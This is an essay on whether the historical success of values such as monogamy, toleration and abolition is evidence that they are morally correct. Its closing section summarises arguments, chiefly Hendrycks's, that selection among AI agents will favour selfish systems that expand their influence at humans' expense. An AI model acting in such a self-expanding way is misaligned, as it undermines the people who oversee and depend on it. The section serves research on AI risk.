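The left side is what she expects her next estimate to be, given what she knows now. If she expected it to be higher, she should have raised her estimate already. New evidence should therefore move her opinion in a direction she can't predict, but liberal opinion has moved mostly one way.

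The slow spread of liberal values is a weak objection to Huemer, who thinks people are biased and can rarely see far beyond the norms of their time. Estimates of the age of the Earth also took several centuries to rise from thousands of years to billions, even though geologists were learning the truth.

Hanson has a better argument from wealth. Richer countries tend to share a set of values that includes many of Huemer's, and a country that suddenly becomes richer tends to move quickly towards them. Yet within a country, people who hold these values are not richer on average. If people were mainly learning moral truths from one another, it is not obvious why opinion would follow national income so closely. This moderately favours the wealth theory, although wealth also pays for schools, and a realist would expect schooling to improve moral judgement.

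### Animals and foreigners

Human self-interest and selection between groups do little to explain concern for animals, which cannot protest. Empathy, moral insight and a desire for consistency could all explain it.

Pollo (2024), in *Animal Ethics and the Anthropocene*, sees the article on animals in the European Union's Lisbon Treaty as a sign of progress. He traces this change in attitudes to cultural, scientific and social developments in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mostly in Europe. But he acknowledges that the scale of factory farming suggests the opposite. According to Huemer (2025), in *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism*, factory farms account for the slaughter of 83 billion animals a year.

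Many people love their dogs but buy meat from pigs that suffered. Empathy explains this better than moral insight does, because people live with their dogs and do not see the pigs. Huemer could reply that people are biased because they like meat, and that moral progress is unfinished. But factory farming is recent, so it is not simply an old injustice that reformers have yet to reach. Concern for animals is strong evidence against an explanation based on self-interest alone, and its unevenness slightly favours empathy over moral insight.

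Attitudes to foreigners fit Cofnas's account somewhat better than Huemer's. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and only 6% thought it spent too little, although aid was less than 1% of the federal budget. Foreigners can ask for help, but they cannot vote and most are far away. Huemer would respond that in earlier centuries people thought it glorious to conquer and enslave foreigners. That is a large improvement, but trade and the danger of modern war also gave countries selfish reasons to stop.

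### Who gained rights first

Cofnas asks why the American revolutionaries did not free their slaves if they had discovered that people are morally equal. He thinks they mainly wanted better treatment for themselves. Their success then encouraged others to demand the same. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which stated that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. In France, revolutionary men declared the rights of man in 1789 but denied women political equality. Olympe de Gouges answered with a declaration of the rights of woman two years later. In 1793, during the Terror, the government banned women's clubs and executed Gouges.

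Huemer would answer that reformers see only a little further than their society does. But some of the revolutionaries evidently held moral views that they were slow to act on. George Washington and Thomas Jefferson both supported ending slavery in principle while they owned slaves, and self-interest explains their delay better than ignorance does.

This account explains less well why powerful people ever gave way. Freeman's interests explain why she sued but not why the court agreed with her, and Cofnas himself suggests that a strong abolitionist movement had made the court receptive. Power and empathy also don't predict the whole order in which groups gained rights. American women were half the population and lived with the men who made the laws, yet the Constitution protected black men's right to vote from 1870 and women's only from 1920.

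Hopster finds that values tend to change when formerly excluded people join the discussion. He counts this in favour of anti-realism, because the people behind moral change were usually groups demanding their due rather than experts solving moral puzzles. But a realist should also expect a discussion to reach better conclusions when it includes slaves, who know more than their masters about what slavery is like. Overall, the order in which groups gained rights moderately supports Cofnas's explanation of why people demanded those rights, but does little to settle why others agreed.

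### Reforms that cost their supporters

Neither self-interest nor selection between groups easily explains Britain's costly campaign against the slave trade, so the campaign is moderate evidence that some kind of conscience played a part.

Cofnas can attribute that conscience to empathy. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to arouse sympathy for slaves, and the novel persuaded many white readers who had nothing to gain from abolition. A realist would say that she helped them see that slavery was wrong. Both explanations are consistent with people making sacrifices for a reform, so those sacrifices can't show which one is correct.

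Hopster cites the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, who argues that people had recognised moral objections to slavery long before the abolitionists succeeded, and that the abolitionists' success depended on wage labour becoming a practical alternative. Washington also limited what he gave up, since his will provided for his slaves' freedom only after his wife's death. This evidence moderately favours explanations that include economic conditions, though a realist can accept that people act on their principles more readily when doing so requires less sacrifice.

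### When values became less liberal

Huemer struggles to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. If Cofnas is right about foragers, the adoption of farming was a major exception. People who had lived as rough equals, at least among men, came under kings who claimed to rule by divine right. Cofnas explains this by competition between groups, which the farmers won. Group selection is a much better explanation of this change than moral insight. Huemer could reply that foragers were never very liberal, because they often slaughtered their neighbours, but they still had more equality to lose than his account suggests.

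Modern reversals, such as Nazi Germany and the recent growth of restrictions on religion, are smaller or shorter. Huemer's theory allows for them, since he expects progress only in the long run. Hopster objects that calling the Nazis extremely biased explains very little. Theories that connect intolerance with hardship or fear at least suggest when such reversals should happen, so these cases moderately favour them. Hopster also thinks anti-realists have an advantage because they can explain both convergence and divergence, but a theory compatible with both gains little support from either.

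Slate Star Codex points out that someone in 1750 could have looked back and concluded that history was moving towards colonialism. By Huemer's reasoning, that person might have taken the trend as evidence that colonialism was right. Huemer could answer that the colonial empires later collapsed, and that colonialism, unlike the liberal changes, was never part of a coherent set. But most of the legal changes on his list are no more than a few centuries old.

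## What a history of success shows about whether a value is justified

Suppose a woman believes in religious toleration and learns that the belief is common in her country only because tolerant cities once outgrew their neighbours. She might decide she has no good reason to hold it, or that its success is a reason to be more confident in it. She might also think, as Korsgaard does, that the origin of a value doesn't settle whether it is right.

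### The debunking schema

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the reasoning that would lead her to give up the belief. It has two premises:

- Causal premise: some process explains why a person holds a belief.
- Epistemic premise: that process does not track the truth.

The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. For example, someone who chose her beliefs by tossing a coin would have no good reason to keep them once she remembered how she got them.

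One of Kahane's examples, from the philosopher Roger Crisp, concerns competition between groups. Crisp suggests that people value accomplishment for its own sake, apart from any pleasure it brings, only because early societies that valued it did better than others. Those societies would have done better whether or not accomplishment has this extra value. If Crisp's explanation is complete, the strong feeling that accomplishment has this value is no evidence that it does.

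This kind of argument can show that a belief lacks support, but not that it is false. Its causal premise is also hard to establish, because it must rule out any process that tracks the truth. As Kahane points out, Einstein might never have studied physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Similarly, imagine that twenty towns debate whether foreigners may sue in their courts, and ten decide that fairness requires letting them. If those ten prosper and the others empty, competition explains why the belief became common, but arguments about fairness may still explain why people in the ten towns hold it.

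*Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* adds that if people sometimes recognise moral reasons, an explanation of their moral beliefs that leaves this out is incomplete, just as a similar explanation of mathematical beliefs would be. The causal premise is therefore more plausible for norms that people copy without thinking than for norms they argue about, and it remains largely unproven for liberal values.

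### How much evidence success provides

Probability theory helps to show what follows if the premises are true. Let C mean that a value is correct, I that it is incorrect, and S that it spread by making groups succeed. Then

P(C | S) / P(I | S) = [P(C) / P(I)] × [P(S | C) / P(S | I)]

The first fraction on the right gives the odds that the value is correct before anyone considers its history. The second compares how likely correct and incorrect values are to spread in this way. If correct values are twice as likely to spread as incorrect ones, even odds become two to one, and if they are half as likely, even odds become one to two. If competition between groups has nothing to do with correctness, the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

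If a value spread for reasons unrelated to its truth, that doesn't count against the value. It only means that the value's popularity isn't evidence for it. Parfit said much the same about attitudes that evolved biologically. Kahane thinks this conclusion sometimes understates the problem, because some moral beliefs rest only on intuition. If competition explains the intuition, the believer may have no other support for the belief. For example, someone who opposes slavery can point to the suffering it causes, but her belief that suffering is bad may rest on intuition.

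### Street's dilemma, from genes to cultures

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) uses this problem against moral realism as a whole. She argues that natural selection gave people basic tendencies, such as caring for their children and returning favours, and that these tendencies shaped their considered moral judgements. Realists have to say whether natural selection had any relation to the moral truths they believe in.

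Street argues that if natural selection had no connection to the truth about values, people have been like sailors who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides choose their course. They could reach the truth only by luck. In Street's view, reflection would not fix this, because people can only test their values against other values, which natural selection has also influenced.

Street thinks evolution favoured some moral judgements because they prompted useful behaviour. She finds this simpler than the obvious explanation that would link evolution to moral truth, which is that ancestors who grasped moral truths survived more often. The judgement that one should return a favour works somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Both connect a situation with a useful response, and the judgement is useful whether or not it is true. She concludes that people should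 keep their values but give up realism, the view that moral truth is independent of people's attitudes. If moral truth depends on those attitudes, it is no mystery that people's values roughly match it.

Street's argument concerns traits that people inherit genetically. Parfit doubted that it works for culture, because having helped a community to flourish does not by itself cast doubt on a belief. Cofnas replies that the means of inheritance makes no difference. In Boyd and Richerson's theory, nobody at any stage has to see that a norm is right.

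Cofnas is right about conquest and extinction, but the case of imitation is less clear. Villagers who copy a neighbouring village because its children are well fed are responding to something that matters morally, even if they never think about morality, while villagers who adopt their conquerors' customs may be responding only to force. Whether a norm's success is evidence for it can therefore depend on how the norm spread, a distinction that does not arise for genes.

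### If survival and cooperation are good

Realists can also explain in another way why the moral beliefs that selection favours might match moral truths. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) explains that two sets of facts can match because a third factor explains both. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, calls this match a pre-established harmony. His third factor, as *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* quotes it, is that survival or reproductive success is "at least somewhat good". Natural selection favours beliefs that help people survive. If survival is good, many of those beliefs will be true, even if nobody perceived their truth.

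In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune argues that evolution made people enjoy things that helped them reproduce, such as food, company and their children's welfare, and that people came to judge these things good. If pleasure is usually good, those judgements are usually right. If it is not, Skarsaune says, many of our beliefs about value are probably false, but that would be no particular problem for realists.

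The same reply can be made about cultural selection. Suppose it is good for people to live in peace and meet one another's needs, and that groups prosper partly by doing so. Competition will then favour some norms that are right, such as keeping promises and not stealing from neighbours. But a group can also prosper by seizing other people's land. Even if it is good that the group survives, that doesn't make it good that its rivals disappear.

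Skarsaune mentions an evolved tendency to treat outsiders worse, which most people he knows reject. He thinks such tendencies influence people's beliefs less than pleasure and pain do. That may be true of individuals, but hostility to outsiders is one of the traits that violent competition between groups most directly favors. The third-factor reply therefore supports cooperation within a group better than it supports the moral equality of all persons.

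The usual objection to the realists' reply is that it is circular. If the debunker has cast doubt on every moral belief, realists can't simply assume that survival or pleasure is good.

### Whether debunking proves too much

In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova answers that debunkers face the same restriction. She considers two standards they might use. Under one, people may keep a belief only if they have an independent reason to think it is true. Then nobody could trust their senses, because every way of checking the senses relies on them. The argument would lead to doubt about everything, including the theory of evolution.

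The other standard says that people should give up a belief if they have good reason to think it is mistaken. This is more sensible, but it requires debunkers to show that the beliefs favoured by selection differ from the true ones. Vavova gives the example of racism. It may once have been useful to distrust people who looked different, yet discrimination by race is wrong. Only someone who already accepts that it is wrong can conclude that selection produced a false moral belief in this case. So if we set aside every moral belief, we can't tell whether selection leads towards moral truth or away from it.

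This is a strong reply to the claim that selection discredits all moral beliefs at once, but it doesn't refute narrower arguments. A person who accepts that everyone's suffering matters can reasonably distrust a planter's belief that slaves were content, since the planter had so much to gain from it. Kahane thinks that such arguments, if they work at all, will discredit many more beliefs than their users intend. That problem is easier to avoid when the argument relies on cultural history. Natural selection may have influenced nearly every basic human attitude, whereas different values spread in different ways, and historians can sometimes tell which ones rulers imposed.

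### Whether social selection could track moral truth

Cofnas describes one kind of selection that could have tracked moral truth. In Boehm's theory, foragers overthrew their dominant males about 250,000 years ago. They then designed rules for the kind of society they wanted and punished people who broke them, usually with ridicule or shunning and occasionally with death. About half the documented executions among nomadic foragers were of men who had tried to dominate or terrorise their group. Over thousands of generations, people who internalised the rules left more descendants, and humans evolved a conscience.

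Cofnas calls this social selection. It is more like animal breeding than ordinary natural selection, because the people who enforced the rules had an aim. If they had understood some moral truths and built them into the rules, their descendants would have inherited a conscience that matched those truths, and the match would not have been a coincidence.

He thinks this probably did not happen. Foragers resented bullies because natural selection had made primates dislike being dominated, and they shared meat because any hunter might come home with nothing. These desires are enough to explain the rules. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the rules also matched moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants.

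The rules often left out women and outsiders, which supports this explanation. Cofnas doesn't consider these gaps a serious problem for realists, since early humans need not have got everything right. But the rules best protected the people who made them, which self-interest predicts more directly than imperfect insight does.

His argument works only if moral truths are independent of human interests. For a naturalist such as Railton, people who design rules to protect one another's interests are responding to part of what makes rules right. Their mistake was to leave out some people's interests.

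### How a useful origin can support a value

A genealogy, in the philosophical sense, is an account of how an idea or value could have arisen. *On possibilising genealogy* (Lorenzini, 2022) credits the philosopher Bernard Williams with distinguishing genealogies that unmask a value from those that vindicate it. Williams's own example of vindication is truthfulness. *Truth and Truthfulness* (Williams, 2002) concerns people's willingness to find out the truth and tell it to others.

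*Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* (Queloz, 2022) sets out the argument that a society does better if its members value truth for its own sake. Everyone needs information about nearby dangers and opportunities, and people can learn much more if they share what they know. But each person often has a reason to lie, or not to bother checking. If people told the truth only when it suited them, others could not rely on what they said. People who value truth for its own sake will sometimes tell it even when a lie would serve them better.

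This history explains why people value truth, but it does not show that the value is an illusion. *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (2018) uses the term "self-effacing functionality" for practices that work only because people engage in them for reasons other than their function. Someone who learns what truthfulness does for her society has a reason to keep valuing it, and not only for its usefulness.

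Queloz adds that a humble origin discredits a value only if we assume that noble things must have noble origins. James Watson admitted that he wanted to become famous by discovering the structure of DNA. But he wanted fame for finding the truth, so his ambition did not make the search insincere.

A lord could tell a similar story about obedience. His estate runs more smoothly if peasants value loyalty for its own sake, because they will then obey even when he isn't watching. This explains why loyalty is useful, but mainly to him. Queloz's view allows for this difference. He thinks a genealogy can vindicate a value when it reveals an important need instead of a sinister motive, and that the genealogy's effect depends partly on who hears it. Williams also proposed a "critical theory test" of whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. A peasant who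 found out that his loyalty came from sermons the lord had paid for would probably think less of it.

Neither Williams nor Queloz shows that truthfulness is right independently of all human attitudes. Williams doesn't need to, because he explains values through human valuing. A realist like Huemer would want them to show it.

### Moral progress as solving problems

The philosopher Philip Kitcher connects success and correctness more closely. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), he describes ethics as a social technology. In his account, early humans cared about one another enough to live together but not enough to do it peacefully, so they agreed on rules to make up for their limited sympathy. A change in the rules is progress if it better solves the problems that limited sympathy causes. Kitcher then explains moral truth in terms of progress. Roughly, a moral claim is true if people would adopt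 it through progressive changes and keep it through all later ones.

If Kitcher is right, the debunker's epistemic premise is false for the norms that spread because they helped people live together well, since that is also what makes them correct.

Sauer, who also believes in progress without moral realism, thinks the ways norms pass from one generation to the next tend to favour improvement. People try new ways of living, social movements demand equality, and research refutes false claims about differences between groups. Institutions preserve the results, so later generations don't have to start again. Sauer borrows Ralph Waldo Emerson's idea that bad government provokes resistance. If the criminal law is too bloody, for example, juries will not convict.

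It is hard to say what counts as a solution. A caste system may keep the peace for centuries, and a massacre can end a quarrel between neighbours. Kitcher can rule these out because he thinks a solution should be acceptable in a discussion that includes everyone affected, where people are well informed and sympathetic to one another. That requirement is reasonable, but it is already a moral one, so people have to decide whose problems count before success can be part of correctness.

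### What old traditions know

Friedrich Hayek thought long-lasting traditions deserve respect even when nobody can explain them. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that rules about property, contracts and honest dealing spread because groups that followed them grew in wealth and numbers. No one designed these rules as a system, and most people who obeyed them couldn't have said what the rules achieved. The rules may therefore reflect more trial and error than any reformer could repeat, and abolishing one because it seems pointless may do harm that is discovered too late.

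People can benefit from a practical custom without knowing why it works. Henrich has written about Amazonian peoples who grate and wash bitter cassava, then leave it for days before eating it. This removes most of the cyanide, whether or not the cooks know it. A cook who skipped a step might notice nothing wrong for years.

Hayek argued that modern societies could not support their large populations without these traditions, not that whatever survives is good. Even this narrower claim holds only if groups tried different rules, competition removed the worse ones, and the world has not changed too much since then. These conditions often fail. At the rates ethnographers recorded in New Guinea, competition between clans takes centuries to spread a norm. Women have voted in most countries for about a century or less, so the reform's survival so far is little evidence of whether it helps societies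 last.

Slavery lasted for thousands of years in many societies. If survival alone measured worth, slavery would have a better record than its abolition. *Evolutionary Success* (2023) makes a similar point about a species that keeps expanding by exhausting its surroundings and destroying its competitors. Many people would hesitate to call it successful, because they judge it by values independent of the process that favoured it. In *On the Darwinian View of Progress*, published in the London Review of Books, the economist Amartya Sen says that the ability to outnumber and outlive rival groups only appears to be a neutral standard. Choosing it over people's freedom or happiness is itself a value judgement.

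Hayek's argument does give reformers a reason to find out what effects a tradition has before they abolish it, though those effects may be a reason to abolish it sooner.

### Four questions, with two examples

Whether success supports a value depends on the details of its history. Four questions bring out the most important ones:

- What did the value succeed at?
- Who benefited, and who paid for it?
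- Did it spread by persuasion and imitation, or by force and fear?
- Would the people who hold it still endorse it if they knew all this?

The history of trust in strangers gives fairly good support for thinking it is justified. Trust helps people borrow, trade and work with others outside their families, and it may have helped make Europe rich. Both sides gain from an honest exchange. But trusting people are easier to cheat, and some may lose the security of a clan.

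Trust in strangers has spread in several ways, perhaps including the Church's marriage rules and competition between firms. Settlers also spread it by displacing other peoples, which is no evidence in its favour, since guns and disease could have spread almost any outlook. But most people who trust strangers would probably be glad to learn that trust benefits both sides. Its history gives them some reason to keep trusting strangers wherever most of them deserve it.

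Martial honour means admiring courage in battle and believing that one must answer an insult or a raid with force. It can deter thieves where there are no police, and it can help a group win wars. It harms the defeated and the group's own young men, as in Turkana raiding. It spreads partly through fear, because men who refuse to fight risk disgrace and groups that can't defend themselves risk defeat.

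A herder who learned this would still have reason to defend his animals and to want to be known for it. He would have less reason to think that an insult deserves violence, and very little once a state protected his herd. The success of raids on peaceful neighbours does not help justify raiding, because what the raiders gain is mostly what their neighbours lose.

Asking people what they would endorse is not enough by itself. A warrior raised to admire conquest might be proud to hear that honour won his people their land. As Street would point out, he is judging his values by other values with the same history. It helps to ask the people who were harmed as well. Two herders from rival peoples could both endorse trust between them, but the one who loses his cattle in a raid is unlikely to endorse the raid. The warrior may answer that the victim's opinion doesn't matter. Showing him that he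 is wrong would take an argument for moral equality, which his people's record of success can't provide.

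## Where group success and moral improvement have gone together and come apart

A value's success is evidence in its favour only if success and moral improvement tend to go together, and historically they sometimes have and sometimes haven't. We can judge which changes were improvements by liberal values and the view that suffering is bad, a standard most people today would accept.

### Monogamous marriage

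About 85% of the societies in the anthropological record let a man marry several women (polygyny). Rich and powerful men gain most from this and usually make the laws, so it is puzzling that most rich countries forbid it. *The puzzle of monogamous marriage* (Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, 2012) argues that monogamy spread because it helped societies compete.

They imagine 20 men and 20 women. The 12 men of highest status each marry, then five of them take a second wife, two a third and one a fourth. This leaves the other eight men with nobody to marry. Men with no prospect of a family have little to lose, so they are more likely to steal and fight. If each man may have only one wife, poor men can marry, and rich men can spend their money on children or businesses instead of more wives.

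There is fairly good evidence that marriage makes men less violent. Henrich and colleagues cite a study by Sampson and colleagues that followed boys from a Massachusetts reform school until the age of 70 and compared each man's married and unmarried years. The men were 35% less likely to commit a crime while married. In China, the one-child policy led to a surplus of men, and provinces introduced it at different times. Edlund and colleagues found that each 0.01 rise in the number of men per woman went with 3% more violent and property crime.

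The weak point is the claim that polygyny leaves many men unmarried. Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato point out in *High rates of polygyny do not lock large proportions of men out* (2025) that the example assumes equal numbers of brides and grooms. If a population grows by 2% a year and men marry women ten years younger, the brides' generation is about 22% larger than the grooms', before allowing for deaths and the slight surplus of boys at birth. Some men can then have several wives while all the other men have one each.

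Gaddy and colleagues also examined 74 censuses from 30 countries. Districts with more polygyny had fewer never-married men in their twenties in 34 of the censuses, and more in only 6. In the American West in 1880, unmarried young men were less common in counties with Mormon polygyny than in others. Gaddy and colleagues suggest that communities where polygyny is common put more pressure on everyone to marry.

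This is much better evidence than Henrich and colleagues' comparison of countries, in which they had little confidence themselves. Monogamy could still help a society in other ways, such as by encouraging fathers to look after their children. In some nineteenth-century Mormon households, an average of 6.9 children per wife survived to age 15 if the husband was poor, compared with 5.5 if he was rich and had more wives. But this may be partly because women who share a husband have fewer births. Highly polygynous countries had an average income of $975 per person in 1985, compared with $2,798 in monogamous tropical countries, but nearly all the highly polygynous countries are in Africa and differ from the others in many other respects.

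Monogamy may also have become common without any competition between groups. *Greater wealth inequality, less polygyny* draws on data from 29 populations and attributes monogamy to the structure of unequal farming societies, where few men could afford a second wife and even very rich men gained less from each additional one. Bauch and McElreath (2016), in *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy*, instead rely on competition between groups. In their simulation, sexually transmitted infections reduce fertility in large polygynous groups, so groups that punish polygyny outgrow them.

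The recent spread of monogamy fits imitation better than it fits moral correctness or group success. Japan banned polygyny in 1880, China in 1953 and India in 1955. Henrich and colleagues attribute such laws to a wish to imitate the West, whether or not monogamy had helped the West succeed.

Even if monogamy does make societies more successful, it may do so for a reason other than the one that matters most morally. In an economic model by Michèle Tertilt, banning polygyny raises income per person much more than letting women decide how many children to have. Henrich and colleagues infer that competition between groups would favour monogamy more directly than equality between the sexes, which may have improved only as a by-product. They also think competition can favour polygyny among groups that live by raiding, because young men who need wealth to marry are willing to raid. Among the Kuria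 of Tanzania, a sister's marriage brings her family cattle, and men without sisters are much more likely to steal cattle.

### Toleration and impartial law in trading states

In trading cities, success and moral improvement seem to have overlapped more directly. A foreign merchant who expects a court to favour locals can take his goods to another port, so a city that depends on trade has a reason to apply the same rules to everyone. Johnson and Koyama's finding that tolerant cities grew faster after 1600 supports this. The effect of impartial law is harder to measure because such law often developed alongside stronger states and larger markets.

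Trade gave cities little reason to be fair to people they did not need as partners. A court can enforce a contract for slaves as impartially as a contract for wool. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, a century after England's Toleration Act.

### How farmers replaced foragers

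About 15,000 years ago, almost everyone lived in small, mobile bands. By 5,000 years ago, Egypt and Mesopotamia had states in which elites controlled the land and inherited their privileges, as *The economics of early inequality* describes. If Cofnas is right that hierarchical farming societies destroyed or absorbed more egalitarian foragers, a society could succeed while treating most of its members badly.

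In *The Spread of Inequality*, Rogers, Deshpande and Feldman (2011) simulated one way inequality could spread even if hierarchy did not make a society more efficient or better at war. Some societies shared resources equally, while in others the upper classes took more. In a stable environment, the unequal societies had smaller populations, suffered more crashes and were more likely to die out. But shortages drove their members to look for new land, so they settled empty territory faster.

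When food supplies varied from year to year, unequal societies had a second advantage. They survived partly because they let the poor starve while the upper classes were spared, whereas in an equal society everyone went short together and the whole group could disappear.

This result depends on migrants taking their class system with them. If the poor could leave by themselves and live as equals, migration might spread equality instead. Rogers and colleagues reply that very few known migrations involved only one class.

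Ancient DNA shows that farmers often replaced foragers. According to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*, farmers of Anatolian origin largely replaced the foragers of western and central Europe. But in the Baltic region, the shift to farming was gradual and involved few or no incoming farmers, so foragers there probably adopted it themselves.

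But the first European farmers may not have been very hierarchical. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* estimates inequality from house sizes and concludes that wealth remained fairly equal long after farming began. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* finds no significant change in the inequality of houses or burials over the five thousand years it covers. House sizes can't reveal every form of domination, such as husbands' power over wives, but these findings suggest that farmers replaced many of Europe's foragers well before steep hierarchies developed, so hierarchy probably didn't give them their advantage.

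Farming may have succeeded even though it made people less healthy. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their genes. Relative to earlier foragers, the first farmers were 3.82 cm shorter than expected. After the researchers controlled more fully for ancestry, the difference fell to 2.82 cm and was no longer statistically significant. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that in many regions farmers and foragers differed less than older research suggested.

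Farming let populations grow, and a large group can displace a small one even if its members are shorter and sicker. A total utilitarian might count the additional lives as an improvement. Someone who cares about how well each person lives would see a loss, at least where health declined.

### What abolition cost Britain

Competition between states did not reliably favour humane ones either, since slaveholding empires such as Rome succeeded. Such empires often reduced violence among their own subjects, but they were not clearly less violent towards their enemies. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies and found little or no evidence that a society's size or centralisation predicted how indiscriminately it killed enemies.

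The British campaign against the slave trade is the hardest case to explain if values spread because they make groups succeed. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, passed a law in 1833 to free its colonial slaves, and spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that this cost about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison, Norway, the most generous donor of development aid in the late twentieth century, gave 1%. About 5,000 British people also died, mainly from disease.

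Most of the estimated cost is trade that Britain gave up. The lost slave trade accounts for 0.55% of national income a year, and lost exports to the West Indies account for 0.54%. The navy, courts and diplomacy together cost only 0.05%, although over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol at the peak around 1850, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The total may be too high if merchants who left the slave trade found other profitable uses for their ships and money. But competitors clearly took business from British colonies, whose share of the world's sugar fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850.

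The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery in the sugar islands was already in decline, and that abolition served the progress of British capitalism. If so, Britain gave up little, and the case would fit well with the view that values spread because they make groups successful. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was still thriving when Britain turned against it. Kaufmann and Pape agree with Drescher and regard Williams's claim as discredited. Sugar production reached a record in 1805, and the West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% between 1803 and 1807. In the first 35 years after abolition, sugar production fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies, while it more than tripled in competing slave economies.

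Many supporters of abolition knew it would cost them money. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. From 1835 to 1846, duties that protected sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then equalised the duties, so people's willingness to pay had limits.

Moral insight alone doesn't explain the campaign. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons had long thought slavery immoral, but did almost nothing about it until the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the change mainly to Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the established Church. Many believed God would punish England for slavery, and saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy as parts of the same corruption. The three largest Dissenting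 groups made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807, but the main parties were so evenly matched that they sometimes needed the Dissenters' support.

A defender of the success account could say that opposition to slavery came with a religion that also helped its members, perhaps by making them disciplined and trustworthy. This is possible, but opposition to slavery would then be a costly side effect of success. A better reply is that Britain was rich and powerful enough to afford the campaign. By the late 1830s, the main remaining importers of slaves were Cuba and Brazil, which were too weak to threaten Britain. The case therefore shows that a country can act on a costly value for two generations, but not that it could do so against an equally strong rival. Kaufmann and Pape know of no other clear example on this scale, and they suspect that societies almost never make such sacrifices purely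 for foreigners.

### Factory farming

Animals on factory farms cannot protest or strike, so they depend on people making a similar sacrifice for them. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, according to Forethought. If chickens feel pain and fear, as seems likely, the harm is enormous.

Factory farming benefits producers and people who buy cheap meat, but how much it enriches a whole country is less clear, especially after counting pollution and disease. Food production is a small part of a rich country's economy, so a rich country that treated animals better would probably not fall far behind its rivals. Competition between groups may therefore do little to prevent reform, but it also gives nobody a reason to start it.

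### When good treatment pays

Treating people well is most likely to make a group successful when its prosperity depends on skilled people who work willingly. An overseer can easily see whether a gang has cut its row of sugar cane, but he may not notice that a clerk is careless or that an engineer is keeping a good idea to himself. Caribbean planters could therefore profit from forced labour, and slave-grown sugar was cheaper than sugar grown by free workers. Henrich and colleagues similarly expect competition to favour monogamy only in complex societies with commerce and highly skilled occupations.

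Group success and moral improvement are also more likely to go together when people can leave. *Modelling the role of environmental circumscription in the evolution of inequality* simulates leaders who take a share of their followers' resources. When moving to another group is harder, followers have fewer alternatives and inequality develops faster. Inequality is also greater when there are fewer groups to join. Slaves on sugar islands, for example, had almost nowhere to go, while merchants could move to another port.

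People who can't leave may still be able to make mistreatment risky. *The economics of early inequality* lists easy access to weapons among the reasons mobile foragers were equal. Slaves in Haiti rebelled in 1791 and took the colony out of the slave economy. Power also explains some oppression that fear of outsiders does not. Cofnas points out that men never regarded women as a dangerous foreign group. They ignored women's wishes because women had less power.

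Finally, groups have more reason to treat one another well if they gain more from trade than from plunder, which is more likely when each side can defend itself and produces something the other wants. But this incentive protects only the trading partners. European merchants and African slave traders both profited from an exchange in which the enslaved people had no say.

These conditions come from a handful of contrasting cases, so researchers would need to test them on others. They also concern only whether moral improvement makes a group more successful, and groups can improve without that benefit. British abolitionists campaigned for people who could not leave and whose forced labour was still profitable, and they succeeded because enough voters and politicians accepted the cost.

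## Are AI agents under selection, and what does it favour in experiments?

Competition can also act on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for people. A company that runs many agents will tend to keep the ones that do well, copy their instructions and drop the rest. Over time its agents may change in ways nobody intended. Researchers disagree about whether this already counts as evolution by natural selection and whether it will make agents more selfish.

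### Domesticated or feral

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will act on AI systems. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals differ, their differences affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring resemble their parents. None of these requires genes. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three because they differ, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones.

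In nature, altruism spreads mainly among relatives and among individuals who return favours. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism will protect humans from AIs that are better than them at everything, so he expects competition to favour selfish systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with two colleagues, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. An AI that helps people build a smarter successor is selfish by this definition if people understand the successor less well, whatever the AI's aims.

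In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a similar warning in the journal PNAS. According to the summary in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, in which selection arises in an open environment.

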